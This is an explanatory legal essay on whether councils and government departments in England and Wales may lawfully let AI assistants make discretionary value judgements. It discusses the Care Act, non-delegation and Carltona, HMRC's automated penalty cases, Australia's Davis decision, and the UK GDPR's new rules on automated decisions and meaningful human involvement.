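# Can Public Bodies Lawfully Delegate Discretionary Value Judgements to AI Assistants?

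## The question and the law behind it

Public bodies in England and Wales get most of their powers from Acts of Parliament, which normally name the person or body that is to use each power. Many of these powers require a judgement, such as whether a disabled adult's needs have a significant impact on well-being, or whether a child needs an education, health and care plan (EHC plan), the legal document that sets out a child's special educational needs and the provision the council must secure. Councils and government departments now use AI assistants in this work. These are systems, usually built on a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to generate text), that summarise, draft or recommend for an official. The legal question is how much of the judgement the official may leave to the assistant.

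Suppose a social worker in an English council visits a man of seventy with early dementia. An AI assistant on her phone transcribes the conversation, writes up the assessment and proposes a finding that his needs have no significant impact on his well-being, so the council has no duty to meet them. She reads the draft, corrects a date and approves it. Regulations under the Care Act 2014 required her to apply a three-part test. The man's needs must arise from an impairment or illness, they must leave him unable to achieve at least two outcomes on a fixed list, such as keeping himself clean and using his home safely, and as a consequence there must be a significant impact on his well-being. The Act gives that decision to the council, which acts through its staff, and the letter will go out in the council's name. Did the council make the decision through her, or did she only sign what the software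 produced? The file may not settle this, because her signature would look the same whether or not she had thought carefully about the draft.

### Powers, duties and value judgements

A statutory power is legal authority that an Act gives to a named person or body, for instance to grant a licence or arrange care. Sometimes the Act also imposes a duty to act. Under the Care Act, a council must meet an adult's eligible needs, subject to conditions about residence and money. It may also meet needs that fall short of the eligibility test. This is a discretion, a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes.

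Once the council concludes that the impact is significant and the other conditions hold, it has a duty and no choice about what to do next. But whether the impact is "significant" is a value judgement, and reasonable people applying the same legal test to the same facts may differ on it. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a Supreme Court judge, gives two more examples from other fields: whether a person is "of good character" and whether a person poses a danger to the community. So a council cannot answer a complaint about an AI-drafted recommendation merely by pointing out that it was under a duty and had no discretion to delegate.

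Whether an applicant is over 18 is a question of fact. The evidence may be poor, but there is a right answer, and if two officials disagree, one of them is wrong. Applying a fixed rule to the facts, such as a rule that only adults with savings below a stated sum qualify, adds only arithmetic. Whether dementia has a significant impact on a man's life is a matter of judgement. Two experienced social workers could read the same notes, understand the law perfectly and still disagree about someone who eats one proper meal a day and has stopped seeing his friends. Parliament deals with that disagreement by choosing whose judgement counts.

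Courts treat factual questions differently from more evaluative ones. In *R (A) v Croydon* (2009), the Supreme Court held that whether a young person is a child is a question of fact on which a court can replace the council's answer with its own, but it left the more evaluative question of whether a child is "in need" to the council.

### What a court examines

A person who thinks a public body has acted unlawfully can apply for judicial review, in which a court tests whether the decision was lawful without deciding the merits afresh. Sales sorts the possible errors into three groups: a flaw in the procedure, a step outside the legal limits of the power, and a result outside the range of reasonable responses. The court usually works from written evidence and rarely hears witnesses. An ordinary civil court would order each side to disclose documents, but a court hearing a judicial review relies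 on the public body's duty of candour, its duty to explain the relevant facts fully.

A 2026 case that did not involve AI shows how close judicial review can come to the merits of a decision. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court quashes Care Act assessment over failure to identify overnight needs* reports a claim against Tower Hamlets by a man with progressive dementia. The council accepted that he woke at night confused and might become distressed, but found that he had no need for overnight care and argued that this was within the range of permissible conclusions. The judge quashed the assessment because the conclusion did not follow from the evidence and the council had not explained how it got from one to the other. Because the judge was examining the reasoning, an AI assistant's draft with the same gap in its reasoning would be open to the same challenge.

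Five grounds of review matter most when software has contributed to a decision. Unlawful delegation occurs when the person given a power by legislation lets someone else exercise it without legal authority (under the Carltona principle, a minister's officials may act for the minister). A decision-maker fetters its discretion by applying a rule, policy or score so rigidly that it never considers the individual case. The relevant considerations ground applies when a decision-maker ignores something the statute requires it to weigh, or weighs something it should have left out. Failure to inquire, a breach of the *Tameside* duty, means deciding without taking reasonable steps to obtain the necessary information. Where statute or fairness requires reasons, which is not always the case, they are inadequate if they do not show the person affected why the decision was made.

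Data-protection law adds separate safeguards, in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, for significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

### How an AI assistant enters a decision

Lewin and Clapp's barristers' slides, *Decision making machines?* (2026), divide automated decision-making into decision support, triage and full automation. Sales similarly distinguishes systems that help an active human decision-taker from systems that leave the human out of individual cases. He suggests that the public body's legal power to use the first kind may not be a significant issue. He is probably right about that power, but this leaves open how much of the value judgement has already passed to the software by the time the human looks at the case. The tools now in use suggest that some of it can pass to the software at every stage.

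AI assistants most often enter public bodies' decision-making through meeting notes. Adult social care staff in Newcastle use Magic Notes, a transcription tool from Beam, and Newcastle City Council states in its public record of the tool that it "does not automate decisions". The tool produces a transcript and a draft summary from a recorded conversation. Staff review the summary and copy it into the case management system as the official note, which then informs assessments and care planning. The council's statement is accurate, but any summary leaves things out, and some instruction determines what. *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes*, Camden Council's notice about a trial of the same product, says that built-in prompts, which the council agreed, extract the "relevant parts of the conversation".

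Deciding what is relevant to an assessment is a legal matter as well as an editorial one. If the man with dementia remarks that he no longer goes to his chess club, an AI assistant prompted to cover washing, dressing and meals may leave the remark out, although well-being under the Care Act includes relationships and recreation. The social worker who was in the room can put it back, but a manager who approves the assessment without having been there would not know that anything was missing.

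Outright mistakes are a different problem from a skewed selection of true statements, because checking the record against the recording will expose only the mistakes. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, for example, cites reports of official records that contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts.

Drafting involves more of the judgement, because wording can emphasise some facts over others. "Manages meals with some prompting" and "does not eat unless someone reminds him" may both be fair descriptions of the same man, but they suggest opposite answers on significance. Fenning (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, reviewed 101 published council case studies and found 17 in social care, mostly about transcribing notes and speeding up reports. The collection also includes AI help with completing EHC plans.

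Other tools make recommendations. The government notice *AI sensors on fridges and kettles helping vulnerable people to live independently* lists one from Dorset that estimates "financially sustainable" personal budgets for adults with eligible needs. A personal budget is the amount the council expects a person's care to cost. Someone had to decide what counts as sustainable, and for whom, before the tool was used. An official who adopts the estimate also adopts that decision, perhaps without knowing that anyone made it.

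Tools that only sort cases can still do much to determine their outcomes. Camden's RentSense pilot, described in the same notice, ranks tenants' rent arrears for attention. The University of Warwick's *AI in LA triage services*, which drew on information requests to 14 councils, describes growing enthusiasm for AI in triage and resource allocation. Sales recalls a Home Office tool that gave visa applications risk ratings, which significantly affected their outcomes. A ranking reflects a judgement about whose problem is worse or whose application deserves suspicion, and the person at the bottom of the list may be left waiting.

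At the far end, software decides alone. PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) mentions a West Berkshire tool that automatically rules out ineligible applicants for a bigger bin. The tool applies a rule, and few people would want a council officer to deliberate over each application. The rule still contains a value choice about which households deserve more bin space, but councillors can read the rule and change it. The social worker's draft is in one way harder to assess, because although a human approves it, the value choices in it may not be written down anywhere she can see.

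The supplier makes some of those choices. Zerilli's *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* identifies two legal dangers for office-holders: fettering their discretion to an in-house algorithm, and improperly delegating it to outside software developers. Automation bias, the habit of deferring to a system despite evidence that it is failing, makes both more likely. A developer can make a choice for the council without intending to, through a default template with a box for "risks" and none for "wishes", or a summary length that leaves room for four points when the resident made nine. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes standardised templates of this general kind in the tools that dozens of English councils are piloting. Camden at least agreed its prompts. Where a supplier adds AI to a product the council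 already owns, which Fenning reports as a risk across the sector, the prompts may never have been discussed.

### How widely public bodies use AI

The best recent survey of councils is the Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025), which ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Of the 104 English councils in its results, 95% were using or exploring AI. Among those councils, 83% had taken up generative AI, which produces text or images, and 20% had taken up predictive AI. In the same group, 44% had used AI in adult health and social care and 31% in children's, while 68% were paying outside suppliers or procuring from them. Of the councils using or procuring from suppliers, 61% said that understanding how AI is embedded in a product was a great or moderate barrier. Only a third of councils replied, and the Association warns against treating them as representative. Councils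 that were keen on AI may well have been more likely to reply.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, found that 85 local authorities were using AI transcription tools in social care, according to CARE. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Institute found social workers were enthusiastic and many said the tools saved time, but that current approaches to ethics and evaluation were "limited and light-touch".

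AI use has spread quickly in central government. The National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* reports that in autumn 2023, 37% of the government bodies that responded to a survey had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. By 2026, all 30 departments in a survey reported in Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* were using it, up from 81% a year before, though this is a trade-press account of research apparently done by a public relations firm.

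Public registers list fewer tools than these surveys suggest. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making as of 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government's own register held 125 records in spring 2026. Publication is mandatory only for central departments and their arm's-length bodies, so a council can use a tool every day without it appearing there. None of these figures shows how often officials adopt or change an AI-drafted recommendation on a test like "significant impact", which is what a claimant would most like to know. Most documented uses in social care involve notes and reports, whereas the social worker's tool also proposes the outcome.

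### Why older cases have to serve

Web searches found no UK judgment or Ombudsman decision on a recommendation that generative AI had drafted for an official in social care or education. One could exist among tribunal decisions, many of which are not published. The closest case found is *Re A, B, C, D* (2026), a care case heard by Recorder Howard in the Family Court at Bournemouth. The mother was representing herself, and the recorder could not trace authorities in a skeleton argument from her friend and asked whether a language model had supplied them. The council's own assessments were not under suspicion.

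The gap extends beyond these two services. Tomlinson and McGurk, in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, report that very few disputes about AI in UK administration have reached a full judicial decision, partly because people often cannot find out that a tool was used on them. They also report that it is hard to say with confidence how a court would apply established law to these systems. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends law reforms for England and Wales, has taken on a project about automated decision-making, which Tomlinson and McGurk expect to last several years. In a passage quoted by Local Government Lawyer, the Commission says that no specific legal framework governs the state's use of these systems, and that public law developed to hold human officials to account.

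The statutes do not help much either. Sales notes that legislators very often gave no thought to automation, even in modern Acts, and he expects the courts to work from established principles, one case at a time. A judge reviewing an AI-drafted care assessment will therefore start with cases about human decision-makers, such as the minister who let somebody else dictate the decision or the Home Secretary who acted as a rubber stamp for his advisers.

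The analogy works best where the assistant does what a junior colleague used to do, since the courts have long accepted that taking advice is not in itself delegation. It is weaker on explanation, because a colleague who left out the chess club can recall why, whereas an AI assistant asked the same question generates new text that may not describe how it produced the first. It is also weaker on scale, because one line in a supplier's prompt can affect every assessment in every council that bought the product, while a colleague's blind spot affects only the cases he handles.

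## Who the law says must decide, and whether a machine can be that person

Anyone checking an AI-assisted decision has to start by finding out who the legislation gives the power to. The Care Act leaves decisions about eligible needs to "a local authority". Under the Children and Families Act 2014, a council must assess a child for an EHC plan if "the authority is of the opinion" that the child may have special educational needs and may need provision under a plan. The power to exclude a pupil from a maintained school belongs to the head teacher. Many immigration and benefits powers belong to "the Secretary of State", and tax legislation often refers to "an officer". The rules about who else may exercise a power depend on which of these terms the legislation uses.

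All of them start from non-delegation, the rule that whoever receives a statutory power must exercise it unless legislation lets someone else do so. The standard example is *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953). Legislation gave local boards the power to suspend dock workers. The London board left suspensions to its port manager, who suspended a group of men during a dispute about unloading sugar. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect, whether or not the men deserved them, because the board had no authority to delegate this disciplinary power. Sales explains the rule as a matter of accountability, since improper delegation lets the person Parliament chose avoid a responsibility that is properly theirs.

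### Ministers and their officials

If courts applied that rule strictly to ministers, central government could not function. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged a wartime requisition order that an assistant secretary, a civil servant, had made on the minister's behalf. Lord Greene upheld the order. He said ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", and responsible officials could therefore exercise them, which is now called the Carltona principle. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, stresses that the principle does not involve delegation. In law, the official acts as the minister's alter ego, so the decision is the minister's own.

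The Carltona principle rests on the minister's responsibility to Parliament for what officials do, and its limits follow from that. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (Butler, 2025) traces these limits through the cases. Courts have extended the principle to executive agencies such as the Highways Agency, because the Secretary of State still answered to Parliament for the agency. In *Bourgass*, however, the Supreme Court refused to extend it to prison governors, who hold a statutory office and have their own constitutional responsibility. Only the Secretary of State could authorise segregating a prisoner beyond 72 hours, and that separate approval was meant to protect the prisoner.

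Legislation can also exclude the principle. In *R v Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a 1973 order detaining Gerry Adams without trial was invalid because the Secretary of State had not personally considered it. The legislation distinguished between making such an order, which was for the Secretary of State, and signing it, which a more junior minister could do. The seriousness of detention without trial supported that reading, although Butler points out that the decision rested mainly on the statutory language.

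No English court has decided whether software can be a minister's alter ego under Carltona. A department might argue that it can, because a minister answers to Parliament for the department's computers as much as for its staff. But Lord Greene's reasoning assumed officials who were themselves responsible. A civil servant has a rank suited to the decision, can refuse an unlawful instruction and can tell a court or a select committee what she was thinking. Sales says that nobody can assume that an official's authority under Carltona also extends to an automated system. A department that let an AI assistant decide cases alone would be taking a considerable risk if Carltona were its only authority. Where the assistant drafts and an official decides, the department does not need to extend the principle, because the official acts for the minister.

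### Councils

A council is a corporation with no minister at its head, so its officers cannot rely on Carltona. Their authority comes from legislation and the council's scheme of delegation, a document listing which officers may take which decisions.

Under the general rule in section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972, a council may arrange for a committee, a sub-committee, one of its officers or another council to carry out its functions. Different rules apply to the functions of the council's executive, usually a leader and cabinet. These functions normally include social care and education. In England, section 9E of the Local Government Act 2000 lets the leader or elected mayor arrange for the cabinet, one of its members, a committee or an officer to carry them out. Welsh councils have similar provisions.

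An AI assistant is on neither list. The nearest word is "officer", and the rest of the 1972 Act makes it very hard to read that word as including software. Councils appoint officers under section 112 on terms that include pay, and section 117 requires officers to disclose any financial interest they have in the council's contracts.

Section 79 of the Care Act lets a council authorise "a person" to exercise most of its adult social care functions, with exceptions that include safeguarding and charging. The law then treats what that person does as the council's own act. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, "person" includes companies and other bodies, so a council could authorise a charity, or even a software company, to carry out assessments, but not the software itself. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a machine could not be an inventor under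 the Patents Act 1977, because an inventor has to be a human being. That Act has a different purpose, but section 79 is no easier to apply to a machine, because it also deals with the authorised person's employees, contracts and criminal liability.

A council that buys an AI assistant under an ordinary software licence has not authorised the supplier to decide anything. If it did authorise the supplier under section 79, and the supplier left the assessments to its own model, the same problem would arise inside the company, which also has to act through people. The council would also remain responsible for decisions made by a contractor. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* argues more generally that a public authority must remain accountable when a private company supplies the system.

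None of this prevents a council from using an AI assistant as an aid. Section 111 of the 1972 Act lets councils do anything that facilitates or is incidental to the discharge of their functions, and software that transcribes a visit or drafts an assessment should fall within those words. The social worker in the example of the man with dementia needs delegated authority to decide on eligibility. If she has that authority and exercises it, her council needs no further power to give her a drafting tool.

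### The tax cases

The closest English decisions on whether a computer can do an officer's job concern late tax returns. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, has long issued routine notices and penalties by computer, although some of the legislation it issues them under refers to an officer.

In *Khan Properties* (2017), a company filed its return about six weeks late and received a penalty notice that named nobody. As Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017) reports, the First-tier Tribunal held that a penalty of this kind had to come from a "flesh and blood human being" who held office in HMRC. The decision relied heavily on the wording of section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970, which lets an authorised officer set a penalty at the amount that "in his opinion" is correct or appropriate. The judge accepted that a computer could carry out an officer's instructions once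 the officer had decided, and he limited his remarks to this type of penalty. In *Expion Silverstone*, a tribunal decision published by BAILII, the judge read section 100 the same way and said the authorised officer "is a real officer" and not a computer.

Taxpayers then made the same argument about section 8 of the same Act, which lets "an officer of the Board" give someone notice to file a return. Without a valid notice, there can be no penalty for filing late. Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw won in the First-tier Tribunal because no named officer had given their notices. The Upper Tribunal (2019) reversed those decisions in *Rogers and Shaw*. It held that section 8 did not require HMRC to identify a particular officer, but that the notice did have to be given under an officer's authority.

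HMRC proved this with statements from four officers describing the system. A team of officers wrote and updated the criteria for choosing who had to file a return. A computer scanned HMRC's database for taxpayers who met them, other officers checked a sample of 200 cases by hand, and a contractor posted the paper notices. The tribunal held that this was enough because the officers had made the decision when they set the criteria, and the computer and the contractor had only carried it out.

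This reasoning helps any public body that automates a fixed rule, because the officers who wrote the rule can be said to have decided every case that falls under it. It helps much less with a value judgement. A council could tell an AI assistant to decide whether a man's needs have a "significant impact" on his well-being, but that instruction would only repeat the statutory test. The weight given to a missed meal or a lost friendship would depend on the model's training and any instructions the supplier had added. No council officer would have settled those criteria, and perhaps nobody else would have.

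Parliament intervened during these disputes. Section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020* lets HMRC do anything an officer can do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". What HMRC does this way has the same effect as if an officer had done it. The section applies retrospectively, except where a taxpayer had won on this point before 11 March 2020.

Peter Marano's case tested how far the section went. HMRC had assessed him for more than £5.7 million in tax and charged him late-filing penalties, including one of £574,422. He required HMRC to prove that an officer had been involved. HMRC's evidence was a microfiche record and computer records showing what its system had sent. The First-tier Tribunal inferred that HMRC's officers must have programmed the system, partly because it did not find it credible that an artificial intelligence was setting its own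 parameters at HMRC in 2013.

The Upper Tribunal in *Marano v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2023) called this speculation, because it found no evidence that officers had decided the criteria that led to the notice. A consultant might have built the penalty program without authority to settle the criteria, or a third party might have run the whole system. Mr Marano would have won on this point under the old law. He lost because the tribunal read section 103 as validating what HMRC does in its own name, including its "fully automated functions", so HMRC had to prove only that the notice was its own.

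Section 103 does not cover public bodies outside the tax system, so the tribunal's findings on the evidence matter more to them than the result does. A council that claims its officers set the criteria for a tool will need to prove it. If the tool came ready-made from a supplier, the council's only evidence may be a contract and a log of the software's output.

### What the Court of Appeal said about artificial intelligence

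Mr Marano appealed again and lost. The Court of Appeal in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) agreed that section 103 had removed the need to prove an officer's involvement. Lady Justice Asplin, with whom the other two judges agreed, added at paragraph 37 that "Section 103 is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence."

Her apparent ruling that HMRC may not use AI under section 103 is probably obiter, which means that later courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. The appeal would have ended in the same way without it. Just before the remark, she recorded both sides' agreement that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves, so neither side had a reason to argue about AI and the court heard no evidence about it. She did not define artificial intelligence, and at paragraph 18 she had already said that the court was not concerned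 with whether section 103 would allow "a fully automated process in which there is no human involvement".

It is still a considered remark from a unanimous Court of Appeal, and it fits the history of the section. When ministers announced the change in 2019, they said it would remove doubt about the large-scale automated processes that HMRC already used. HMRC's own barrister had accepted in the Upper Tribunal that section 103 did not allow HMRC to act without any human involvement. Lady Justice Asplin also observed that a public body can act only through individuals, whether or not they use computers. The safest reading is that Parliament was validating programs that apply criteria set by people. A department that wanted a model to form its own view of a taxpayer's case would need a better authority than section 103.

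The remark should not worry an official who uses an AI assistant to help her with a decision she makes herself. The Upper Tribunal had said that the words about computers were "obviously not there merely to permit" officers to use a computer in their work, which implies that they already could.

Because HMRC no longer has to prove that a human was involved, a taxpayer who suspects that an AI system decided his case will have to raise the point himself, probably with very little information. But the Upper Tribunal said that a taxpayer can still argue that a notice is invalid for some other reason.

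The penalties in *Marano* were also easy to automate, since legislation fixes the amounts and the computer could correctly work out 5% of the tax. But someone still had to consider whether 5% was fair, because HMRC may reduce a penalty because of "special circumstances". Mr Marano had told HMRC about the tax and paid it long before the penalties arrived. The Upper Tribunal held that the First-tier Tribunal had been wrong to rule out his early payment as a special circumstance, and it sent that question back to a new panel.

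Parliament has gone further for social security. Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, a benefits decision may be made by an officer acting under the Secretary of State's authority or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Section 103 treats the computer as HMRC's means of acting, whereas under the 1998 Act the computer itself makes the decision. The 1998 Act covers "any decision", with no exception for value judgements. But Parliament may not have had in mind a system that weighs evidence about a disabled person's daily life, and a claimant could argue for a narrower reading. The other grounds of judicial review would apply either way.

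Section 2 also weakens the argument that an officer's authority to decide extends to a computer. If it did, Parliament would not have needed to mention computers separately. The government would answer that legislation often confirms what was already lawful, which is how ministers presented section 103. Even so, neither the Care Act nor the Children and Families Act contains anything like section 2, and a council would find it hard to persuade a court that either Act implicitly allows a computer to decide.

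### Sorting cases before anyone decides

An AI assistant that controls which cases a decision-maker sees can affect the outcome without making the formal decision. The best authority on this is Australian and involved human officials. Section 351 of Australia's Migration Act lets the immigration minister replace a tribunal's decision with a more favourable one if the minister thinks it is in the public interest. Only the minister personally may use the power, and nobody can make the minister consider a case. In 2016 the minister instructed officials to pass on only requests they assessed as having "unique or exceptional circumstances". According to the blog Administrative Law Matters, officials did not pass on the requests in the two cases that went to court.

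The High Court of Australia in *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023) held by six to one that the instructions were unlawful. The leading judgment divided the minister's power into two decisions, whether to consider a case at all and whether to substitute a better outcome, each involving "a discretionary value judgment". The minister could decide in advance not to consider any case that did not meet objective criteria, and could leave officials to apply those criteria. The minister could not exclude cases based on an official's view of whether intervention was in the public interest, because that would abdicate the core of the power. *Constitutional case* (AGS, 2023), a note by the Australian Government Solicitor, which acted for the losing side, records that the judges regarded "unique or exceptional circumstances" as "an approximation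 of the public interest".

Justice Edelman compared the 2016 instructions with an earlier set from 2009, under which the minister received a summary of every first request. He thought officials under the earlier system had only assisted the minister. Justice Steward, who dissented, thought the 2016 system was lawful too. The minister had no duty to consider any request, so in Justice Steward's view, instructions about which ones to refer to the minister deprived nobody of anything.

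If a minister with a personal power of this kind used an AI assistant to close every request that it classed as unexceptional, the practice would be unlawful under the reasoning in *Davis*. A program that rejected requests lacking a required document would be much easier to defend. A tool that summarised every request for the minister would resemble the 2009 system. A tool that ranked requests is harder to classify. If the minister works through the whole list, the ranking affects only the order, but if the minister only ever has time for the first fifty, the tool has in practice decided which requests fail.

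*Davis* would not bind an English court, which could easily distinguish it. The judgment depended on the word "personally" in section 351 and on the limits of executive power under the Australian constitution. Most powers in English social care and education do not have to be exercised personally. A council can let an officer decide who gets a care assessment, so it can also let an officer sift the requests.

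The court's treatment of the sift as part of the power does carry over. Section 9 of the Care Act requires a council to assess an adult if it appears to the council that the adult may have needs for care and support. If a triage tool closes a referral because it classes the caller as having no such needs, that question has been answered and the caller will get no assessment. A council officer with delegated authority could lawfully have given the same answer, but the tool has no such authority. The council would therefore have to show that one of its officers had made the decision, either in the individual case or by setting criteria definite enough to satisfy the reasoning in *Rogers and Shaw*.

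### Is non-delegation still a useful limit?

Academics disagree about how much protection the non-delegation doctrine offers against public bodies' use of machine learning. Casale has argued that limits on delegation could offer significant protection, but Butler thinks the courts have made the doctrine so permissive that it will seldom apply to the choices that matter.

Butler's main complaint is that courts look at who took the final decision. In *New College London* (2013), the Supreme Court considered the confirmation a college issues when it accepts a foreign student. The Home Office treated this as strong evidence in favour of a visa, but it still made the final decision and refused a significant number of applicants who had one, so it had not delegated its power to the colleges. He sees a close parallel with an AI-drafted recommendation. However influential the draft is, the council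 can point to the official who approved it. Courts then overlook the choices that shaped the draft, such as which data the developer used and which kinds of error it was prepared to accept, because those choices came earlier.

He also criticises the courts for treating a power as either entirely delegable or not delegable at all. Since no minister or chief constable could handle every case in person, courts usually conclude that Parliament must have meant to allow delegation, which lets important choices pass down along with routine ones. Once a power is delegable, courts do little to check who receives it. For instance, a chief constable must choose an appropriate person to act for him, but the court will not ask whether he chose the best one.

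Butler finds a possible solution in *Noon v Matthews* (2014). The Conservators of the River Cam had left their river manager to prosecute people who ran punts unlawfully. The High Court held that the Conservators had to set the policy on prosecutions themselves but could leave individual cases to the manager. On the same approach, a court could require senior people in a council to settle the main design choices in an AI tool. Butler thinks this is more practical than asking them to review thousands of cases, because a tool has a limited number of design choices. He doubts that the courts will take this approach on their own, since the higher courts have not adopted the distinction between policy and individual cases, and it can be hard to say where one ends and the other begins. He expects legislation may be necessary.

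Sales and Butler could both be right, because they are mainly concerned with different cases. Sales warns public bodies that they cannot treat a machine as another delegate, and his warning applies most strongly where no human takes part in the individual case. He adds that courts will have to consider whether such a system's output is legally a "decision", a question that divided an Australian court in *Pintarich*. Butler is concerned with cases like the social worker's, where a human does take part and the doctrine is therefore too easily satisfied.

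Others think the problem is exaggerated because software is only a tool of the person who operates it. A post published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017), mainly about American law, compares machine learning to the devices governments have long used to weigh and measure things, and concludes that officials can adopt it under existing law. English law offers some support. In *R v Skinner* (1968), the Court of Appeal held that the Home Secretary did not have to approve a breath-testing device personally, and nobody supposes that police who use the device delegate anything to it.

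The comparison holds for a good deal of software, including the HMRC program in *Rogers and Shaw*, but it is weaker for value judgements. The amount of alcohol in someone's breath has a true value, so a laboratory can check whether a breath test measures it accurately. No instrument can check whether loneliness has a significant impact on a man's well-being. Parliament gave that question to the council because somebody had to judge it. An official who accepts the assistant's answer as if it were a measurement has let the assistant make the judgement, even if she calls it a tool. It is fair to call it a tool if she treats its answer as a draft to be challenged.

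### Why a better model does not solve the problem

Improvements in AI will not remove these difficulties, because non-delegation concerns whom Parliament chose to decide, not who would decide best. If an AI assistant assessed needs more accurately and consistently than most social workers, that would be a serious argument for changing the law, but it would not help a public body defend a decision under the law as it stands.

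The tribunal in *Rogers and Shaw* gave the example of a police constable who tells a taxpayer to file a return. The demand would have no legal force unless the constable were also an officer of HMRC, even if the constable were an expert on tax. Similarly, a prison governor probably knows a prisoner far better than an official in Whitehall does, but the Supreme Court in *Bourgass* held that the governor could not give the Secretary of State's approval. Evidence that a model performs well is relevant to questions other than who may decide, including whether it was reasonable to rely on the model's work.

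A public body could argue that old words should take on new meanings. Courts generally treat an Act as "always speaking", so they can apply its language to things that did not exist when Parliament passed it. HMRC's case in *Marano* touched on this, but the Court of Appeal heard only brief argument and did not need to decide the point. The approach works well when the new thing does what the old word described, as when a court treats an email as a document. "Officer" is harder to extend, because it describes someone whom the council appoints, pays and can discipline, and making a model more accurate does not give it any of those characteristics.

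Greater capability may even make a model's use harder to defend legally. HMRC succeeded in *Rogers and Shaw* because its officers could state the criteria and the computer only applied them. The more a model can weigh evidence for itself, the less its operators need to specify in advance, and the harder it becomes to describe the outcome as their decision. Parliament could supply the missing authority quite easily. In *Davis*, Justice Edelman remarked that one more subsection would have allowed officials to do the sifting.

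## Legislation that restricts or permits decisions by machine

Parliament has allowed computers to do officials' work at HMRC and in the benefits system. Most public bodies have no such provision, but they must comply with data-protection law, which covers nearly every decision about an identifiable person. How that law applies depends on how much a human contributed to the decision, regardless of who holds the statutory power.

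The main legislation is the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which keeps the EU title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22 used to give people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, unless a contract made it necessary, the law authorised it or the person had explicitly consented. Section 80 (*Automated decision-making*) of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, of the law firm TLT, describes this in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The new articles came into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

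### When Articles 22A to 22D apply

Under Article 22A, a decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a "similarly significant" one. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists refusing a public service, setting a tax bill and issuing a penalty as legal effects. It includes health, housing and access to education among the interests that can make an effect similarly significant. A finding that a man with dementia has no eligible needs is significant because it determines whether the council owes him a duty. A finding in his favour would be significant too, because Article 22A is not limited to adverse effects, unlike the parallel rules for law enforcement in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

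The legislation does not define "decision". The ICO reads it broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. But it thinks that a system which merely applies a simple rule that a human has set makes no decision of its own. Its example is a business that has chosen in advance which payment cards to accept. This resembles the reasoning in *Rogers and Shaw*, where the tribunal attributed computer-issued tax notices to the officers who wrote the criteria.

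This reading of Article 22A is open to doubt. An automatic penalty changes what a person owes, however simple the rule behind it, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) accepts that even systems without complex algorithms can fall within the provisions. The doubt matters less for AI assistants, because a language model that proposes "no significant impact" has evaluated the person's circumstances under any reading.

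Under Article 22A, a decision is "based solely on automated processing" when it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The old article did not define "solely". *Humans in the lead*, a report from LOTI (2026), which works with London councils on technology, traces the earlier reading to a recital that referred to decisions "without any human intervention" and to European guidelines that called for more than a token gesture. Parliament has now put the more demanding version in the legislation.

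Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate aspects of a person, including their health. An assistant that estimates how badly dementia limits someone's daily life is probably profiling them. The ICO says profiling deserves attention because human reviewers may find its results hard to explain or challenge.

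### What the ICO regards as meaningful involvement

The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and has closed the consultation. Its *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026, and on 13 November its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the previous guidance remains available until the new version is final. What follows is therefore the regulator's considered view, which it may still revise and which a court need not share.

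In the ICO's view, a human should review the decision about each person at a point where the review can affect the outcome. The reviewer should have the discretion and authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. Spot checks are insufficient because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because it happens long before any case arises, and neither does entering the data. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

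Most of these criteria favour the council in the example of the man with dementia. The social worker met him, had authority to reject the proposed finding, and saw it before anyone acted on it. It is less clear whether her review affected the outcome, because she changed only a date. The ICO's criterion of "actual impact on the outcome" cannot require a reviewer to disagree, because the ICO counts as meaningful the involvement of a human resources manager who looks at the data behind an automated lateness alert and then issues the warning that the alert pointed towards. If the social worker compared the proposed finding with what she had seen and heard in the man's home, she too was meaningfully involved, even though she agreed with it. If she read the draft only to catch transcription errors, she was not meaningfully involved in the finding.

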